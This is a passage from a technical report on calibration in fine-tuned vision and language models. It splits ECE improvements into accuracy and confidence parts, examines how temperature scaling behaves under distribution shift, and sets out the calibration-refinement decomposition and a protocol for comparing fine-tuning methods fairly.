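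Samplawski and colleagues judge BLoB, ScalaBL and training-free Bayesianization more promising than Laplace-LoRA, which they call inconsistent across datasets. They found that Bayesian adapters help most when the base model contains little information about the task and there are few training examples. With about 10,000 WinoGrande examples, all the methods performed similarly. They suggest that collecting a validation set and fitting a temperature is probably simpler for a developer who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier.

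## Telling calibration gains from accuracy gains: the CLIP results taken apart

Temperature scaling probably kept up with Bayesian adapters on shifted questions because much of the adapters' benefit comes from lowering confidence on nearly every input. But a fine-tuning method can also reduce ECE by raising accuracy, without lowering confidence. Suppose a model is 80% confident on shifted data and right 60% of the time, so its ECE is 20 points. A better method could halve that to 10 points by raising accuracy to 70%, by lowering confidence to 70%, or by moving each 5 points toward the other.

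### Working out mean confidence from accuracy and ECE

Few papers report mean confidence, but accuracy and ECE limit what it can be. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a study of language models that grade other models' answers, prove the general form of the rule used in earlier sections: mean confidence differs from accuracy by at most the calibration error. When two models are both overconfident in every bin, so that mean confidence is exactly accuracy plus ECE, the difference in their ECEs splits into two parts:

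$$\text{ECE}_1 - \text{ECE}_2 = \underbrace{(\text{accuracy}_2 - \text{accuracy}_1)}_{\text{accuracy part}} + \underbrace{(\text{confidence}_1 - \text{confidence}_2)}_{\text{confidence part}}$$

This is bookkeeping and doesn't identify causes. Whatever makes a model more accurate will often make it more confident too.

A model whose mean confidence equals its accuracy can still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and gives half its predictions 50% confidence and the other half 100%, so its mean confidence is also 75%. If it gets 50% of the first half and all of the second half right, its ECE is zero. If it gets all of the first half and 50% of the second half right, its ECE is 50 points.

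### Splitting the gains

The table applies this split to Oh and colleagues' CLIP results, averaged over the five ImageNet shifts, and to two language-model results. The confidences were calculated for this report as accuracy plus ECE, which assumes overconfidence in every bin. A negative number means the change would have worsened calibration on its own. Some parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

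| Change | Mean confidence (%) | Fall in ECE | Accuracy part | Confidence part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP: full fine-tuning → weight interpolation | 79.4 → 74.5 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| CLIP: full fine-tuning → LP-FT | 79.4 → 74.6 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| CLIP: LP-FT → weight interpolation | 74.6 → 75.6 | 0.7 | 1.7 | −1.0 |
| CLIP: FLYP → weight interpolation | 77.8 → 78.7 | 3.1 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| RoBERTa on MNLI: full fine-tuning → LoRA | 83.9 → 79.2 | 2.4 | −2.4 | 4.7 |
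| Llama 2 7B on ARC-Challenge: LoRA → Laplace-LoRA | 90.1 → 78.0 | 13.4 | 1.3 | 12.1 |

Half of the calibration improvement from interpolating the fully fine-tuned CLIP model came from higher accuracy and half from lower confidence. For LP-FT's advantage over full fine-tuning, one third came from higher accuracy and two thirds from lower confidence.

Interpolating with the zero-shot weights apparently raised the LP-FT and FLYP models' confidence by about a point, so their ECE fell only because accuracy rose. Interpolation therefore doesn't always lower confidence, even when a model is far too confident under shift.

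In He and colleagues' experiments on MNLI, replacing full fine-tuning with LoRA lowered both accuracy and ECE by about 2.4 points. Confidence must have dropped by about 4.7 points, with half of that drop only offsetting the loss in accuracy. They didn't apply temperature scaling, so it is unknown whether full fine-tuning with temperature scaling would have been just as well calibrated and more accurate. With Laplace-LoRA, about nine tenths of the improvement in calibration on ARC-Challenge came from lower confidence.

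### Are the CLIP models overconfident in every bin?

A reliability diagram for each shifted dataset is the direct check. Oh and colleagues include reliability diagrams in their appendix but don't tabulate mean confidence. Without checking every bin, we can treat the confidences in the table only as upper limits.

Temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on ImageNet, reduced the ECE of both full fine-tuning and LP-FT on all five shifted datasets. Both models were probably overconfident on ImageNet, in which case the temperature lowered their confidence. The lower ECE on the shifted datasets is then indirect evidence that they were mainly overconfident there too, though perhaps not in every bin.

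The condition seems least likely to hold for the interpolated model on ImageNet-R. Interpolation raised the fully fine-tuned model's accuracy there from 70.1% to 77.2%, but lowered its ECE only from 11.6 points to 7.4. If the model was still overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence rose from 81.8% to 84.6%, whereas on the other four shifts it fell by 5 to 8 points. It may instead have become underconfident. At the extreme, if it was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence on ImageNet-R would be 69.8%, and its average over the five shifts would be 71.5% instead of 74.5%.

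On average, accuracy accounts for one third of LP-FT's calibration gain over full fine-tuning, but the share varies widely between shifts. On ImageNet-A, LP-FT's ECE was 9.5 points lower than full fine-tuning's, and accuracy accounted for 5.3 of those points. On the sketches, its ECE was 8.9 points lower, and accuracy accounted for only 1.2.

### The comparison after temperature scaling

Oh and colleagues also chose each model's temperature by its ECE on ImageNet, then measured calibration again. The last column adds accuracy and ECE as before.

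| Method | ID ECE, before → after | OOD ECE, before → after | OOD confidence after scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 8.84 → 4.63 | 21.86 → 12.59 | 70.1 |
| LP-FT | 5.05 → 3.82 | 14.68 → 9.79 | 69.7 |
| FLYP | 6.35 → 3.92 | 18.36 → 12.17 | 71.6 |
| Lipsum-FT | 3.84 → 3.80 | 9.14 → 9.98 | 71.0 |
| CaRot | 4.70 → 4.01 | 7.91 → 9.31 | 71.9 |

(The paper's table also has a row for zero-shot CLIP, but it repeats FLYP's figures in every column, which must be a copying error. The strict test therefore can't be repeated with rescaled models.)

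After rescaling, the difference in OOD ECE between the best and worst methods shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. LP-FT's lead over full fine-tuning shrank from 7.2 points to 2.8, and its higher accuracy accounts for 2.4 of the remaining 2.8 points. All five methods also seem to be about equally confident under shift once rescaled, between 70% and 72%. On this backbone, most of the original differences between methods reflected logit scale, and much of what remained reflected accuracy. This reading is less certain for LP-FT, because the paper appears to mix results from two LP-FT models.

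Temperature scaling and interpolation reduced the ECE of full fine-tuning almost equally. Scaling lowered confidence by about 9 points and left accuracy unchanged, while interpolation lowered confidence and raised accuracy by about 5 points each. Combining them might therefore work better than using either alone. The interpolated model has an accuracy of 62.4%, so if temperature scaling brought its confidence to 70%, its OOD ECE would be about 8 points, close to the 7.4 of zero-shot CLIP. Oh and colleagues don't report this combination.

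### Why scaling made CaRot worse

Temperature scaling raised the OOD ECE of CaRot and Lipsum-FT. For both methods, ECE rose on four of the five shifts and fell on ImageNet-R. Oh and colleagues point out that CaRot had already adjusted its confidence for each input during training.

Underconfidence on ImageNet would explain the pattern more fully. The fitted temperature would then be below 1 and would raise confidence on every dataset. This would improve calibration on ImageNet, and on ImageNet-R if the model was underconfident there too, but worsen it wherever the model was already overconfident.

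Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this behaviour in other image models. They compared three newer models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA), which were underconfident on ImageNet, with three older ones. From ImageNet to ImageNetV2, the newer models' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older models' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. Distribution shift generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, which made the older models more overconfident but partly corrected the newer models' underconfidence.

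Temperature scaling removes this safety margin. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet from 9.4 points to 1.6. But when Hekler and colleagues corrupted the images with noise, blur and similar effects, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points at the two most severe levels.

A two-class example shows how this happens. Suppose a model gives every ID input 78% confidence and every shifted input 73%, and its accuracy is 85% on ID data and 70% on shifted data. Its ECE is then 7 points on ID data and 3 on shifted data. Matching confidence to accuracy on ID data requires multiplying the logits by 1.37. This raises confidence on the shifted data to 80%, so ECE there rises to 10 points.

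CaRot's low OOD error may therefore depend partly on being underconfident on ImageNet by about the right amount for these shifts. If so, it would be underconfident under smaller shifts and overconfident under larger ones. The signed difference between mean confidence and accuracy on ImageNet would show whether this is correct.

### Why one temperature can't follow a shift

A temperature fitted on ID data can be too low under shift, as it was for RoBERTa on Twitter, because the ID data don't show how many more errors the model will make. Oh and colleagues attribute the limited effect of temperature scaling to the fact that it applies the same correction to familiar and unfamiliar images.

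Temperature scaling sometimes barely changes calibration under shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests models that analyse satellite images and fits the temperature on clear images. Under medium-severity cloud cover, one model's ECE was 40.0 points before scaling and 40.3 after. Replacing the model's head with one based on a Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty explicitly, roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled ECE on clear images, from about 3.6 points to 10.8.

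Unlabelled examples from the target distribution can help only under further assumptions. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the relation between inputs and labels can change freely, no method can guarantee calibration from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. For some pairs of target distributions that look identical without labels, any method has a calibration error of at least 25 points on one of the two.

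Covariate shift rules out such cases. A developer can then weight each ID example by how much more common it is in the target data and fit the temperature on the weighted examples. With exact weights, this minimises the loss on the target data. But the ID data must cover every kind of target input, and a collection of photographs contains few images that look like sketches.

A few target labels may be more useful. In Afrin and Shihab's experiments with language models as graders, a temperature fitted on 16 labelled examples from the new task had a harm rate of 9%. Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the rescaled logit, had a harm rate of 34% when fitted on the old task. These graders weren't fine-tuned for the tasks, so the figures don't carry over directly to fine-tuned classifiers.

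### Using the original CLIP as a reference

*Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* proposes a correction that varies from image to image and needs no labels. It runs both the original and the fine-tuned CLIP on each test image and measures how far apart their logits are:

$$z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |P_i - \hat P_i|, \qquad \gamma = \alpha\, e^{-kz}$$

Here $N$ is the number of classes, and $P_i$ and $\hat P_i$ are the fine-tuned and original logits for class $i$, before CLIP multiplies them by its scale of about 100. The method multiplies the fine-tuned logits by $\gamma$, so the predicted class stays the same. The defaults are $\alpha = 1.10$ and $k = 15$.

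If fine-tuning hardly changed the logits for an image, $\gamma$ is close to 1.10 and confidence rises slightly. At $z = 0.0064$, $\gamma$ is 1 and confidence stays the same. Beyond that point, confidence falls. For example, with two classes and a logit margin of 4 after scaling, the fine-tuned model is 98% confident before $\gamma$ is applied. Its confidence drops to 96% at $z = 0.02$, where $\gamma$ is 0.81, and to 89% at $z = 0.05$, where $\gamma$ is 0.52.

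Because the factor depends on the image, this method can change which predictions rank as most confident, even with two classes. It treats a large departure from the original CLIP's logits as a warning that fine-tuning may have inflated confidence, without assuming that the original CLIP is right or even perfectly calibrated.

The researchers tested the method on CLIP ViT-B/16 with five kinds of prompt tuning. On average across the five, it lowered ECE from 4.22 points to 3.27 when the visual domain changed and from 4.25 to 3.99 on other datasets. On classes absent from the training data, an extended version, which squares $\gamma$ when it is below 0.9 or above 1, lowered ECE from 5.31 to 4.19. The basic version lowered it only to 4.88, and raised it from 4.29 to 4.71 for one of the five, PromptSRC.

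These improvements are small partly because the prompt-tuned models were already fairly well calibrated. The paper doesn't test the correction on a fully fine-tuned CLIP model, which would be much more overconfident. The default constants might not suit such a model, since training all the weights can move the logits much further. After LP-FT with a randomly initialised head, the two sets of logits might not be on the same scale.

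The paper compares the correction with temperature scaling only on the training classes, where temperature scaling had a slightly lower average ECE (3.00 points against 3.31). The ablations also omit a useful baseline, the best single factor for all images. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement under shift comes from adjusting each image separately and how much from lowering confidence overall.

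### Calibration and refinement

Accuracy and ECE together still miss an important property of a model, which is whether its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. NLL and the Brier score, the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the label vector, both take this into account. In *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025), Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues use a known decomposition of these scores:

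$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[d(f(X), C)\big]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[e(C)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

$f(X)$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, and $C$ contains the actual class frequencies among all inputs that get that prediction. For NLL, $d$ is the KL divergence and $e(C)$ is the entropy, which is largest when all classes are equally common. For the Brier score, $d$ is the squared distance and $e(C)$ is $\sum_i C_i(1 - C_i)$.

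Berta and colleagues prove that the calibration term equals the loss that the best possible recalibration would remove. The refinement term is the loss that would remain. Temperature scaling changes only the calibration term, because inputs with different predictions before scaling still have different predictions afterwards.

The 100 two-class predictions used earlier to explain ECE show the difference. The model made 60 of them at 0.9 confidence and got 45 right, and made the other 40 at 0.6 confidence and got 22 right. The table compares that model with two recalibrated versions that predict the same classes, assuming that each success rate is the same for both classes.

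| Confidence | Accuracy (%) | ECE | NLL | Calibration part | Refinement part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 67 | 11 | 0.670 | 0.057 | 0.613 |
| 0.75 and 0.55 | 67 | 0 | 0.613 | 0 | 0.613 |
| 0.67 for every prediction | 67 | 0 | 0.634 | 0 | 0.634 |

The two recalibrated versions have the same accuracy and the same ECE. But the last one gives every prediction the same confidence, so its confidence no longer indicates which predictions are more likely to be right, and its refinement term is higher. A hospital couldn't use it to pick out low-confidence cases to send to a doctor.

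Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, replaced every confidence of an ImageNet vision transformer with one number estimated on held-out images, and divided the remaining probability equally among the other classes. ECE fell from 9.42 points to 0.18, far below the 2.59 that temperature scaling achieved, and accuracy stayed at 85.1%. But NLL rose from 0.65 to 1.45, whereas temperature scaling lowered it to 0.57. Judged by accuracy and ECE alone, the constant confidence would have looked better than temperature scaling, even though it can't show which predictions are more likely to be correct.

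Less extreme methods can have the same problem. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) reports that existing calibration methods can improve calibration metrics while making refinement worse. Oh and colleagues compare their CLIP models by accuracy and ECE, as He and colleagues do for RoBERTa, so neither comparison can rule out worse refinement. The published CLIP figures don't show whether LP-FT or CaRot has better or worse refinement than full fine-tuning.

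The decomposition also affects when to stop training. Berta and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration and refinement were best at different epochs, so stopping at the lowest validation loss is a compromise that is optimal for neither. They recommend choosing the epoch with the lowest loss after temperature scaling, then applying that temperature. This works well on ID data, but under shift the temperature may be wrong, so the model from a later epoch could have better refinement and still be more overconfident.

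### A protocol for a fair comparison

A study that wants to show that one fine-tuning method preserves calibration better than another could proceed as follows.

1. Test the pretrained model on every dataset, with the same prompts or captions and the same recalibration as the fine-tuned models. Without it, only the weak test is possible.

2. Compare the methods at equal training loss or equal ID accuracy instead of after equal numbers of epochs. Nakkiran and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, found that networks are typically well calibrated on their own training data, and that calibration worsens on new ID data by no more than accuracy does, so underfitting alone can make a method look better calibrated. Saving checkpoints throughout training makes it possible to plot OOD calibration error against training loss for each method.

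3. Report accuracy, mean confidence and the sign of the difference for each shifted dataset separately. In an average over datasets, underconfidence on one can cancel overconfidence on another.

4. Report NLL or the Brier score as well as ECE, each before and after temperature scaling on ID data. Then fit another temperature on half of the labelled shifted data and measure NLL on the other half. That result estimates refinement under shift, and the improvement over the ID temperature estimates how much calibration error the ID temperature left behind.

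5. Repeat the training with several random seeds. In He and colleagues' experiments on Twitter, ECE had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points between runs. With five runs per method, the difference between two averages then has a standard error of about 0.3 points. That is enough to detect a difference of one point, but not the half point that separated CaRot from zero-shot CLIP.

6. Add a calibration measure that doesn't depend on bins. SmoothECE, for example, estimates accuracy at each confidence level from a weighted average of nearby predictions. For Chidambaram and Ge's temperature-scaled model, ordinary ECE was 2.59 points and SmoothECE was 2.60, but a version with adaptive bins gave 5.46.

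Researchers who have kept their models' logits and the correct labels can do much of this without further training, including computing the mean confidences, NLL and both temperatures. Matching the training loss requires saved checkpoints, and adding seeds requires new runs. Repeated runs would take less compute with a smaller training set, but the ranking of the methods might then change.
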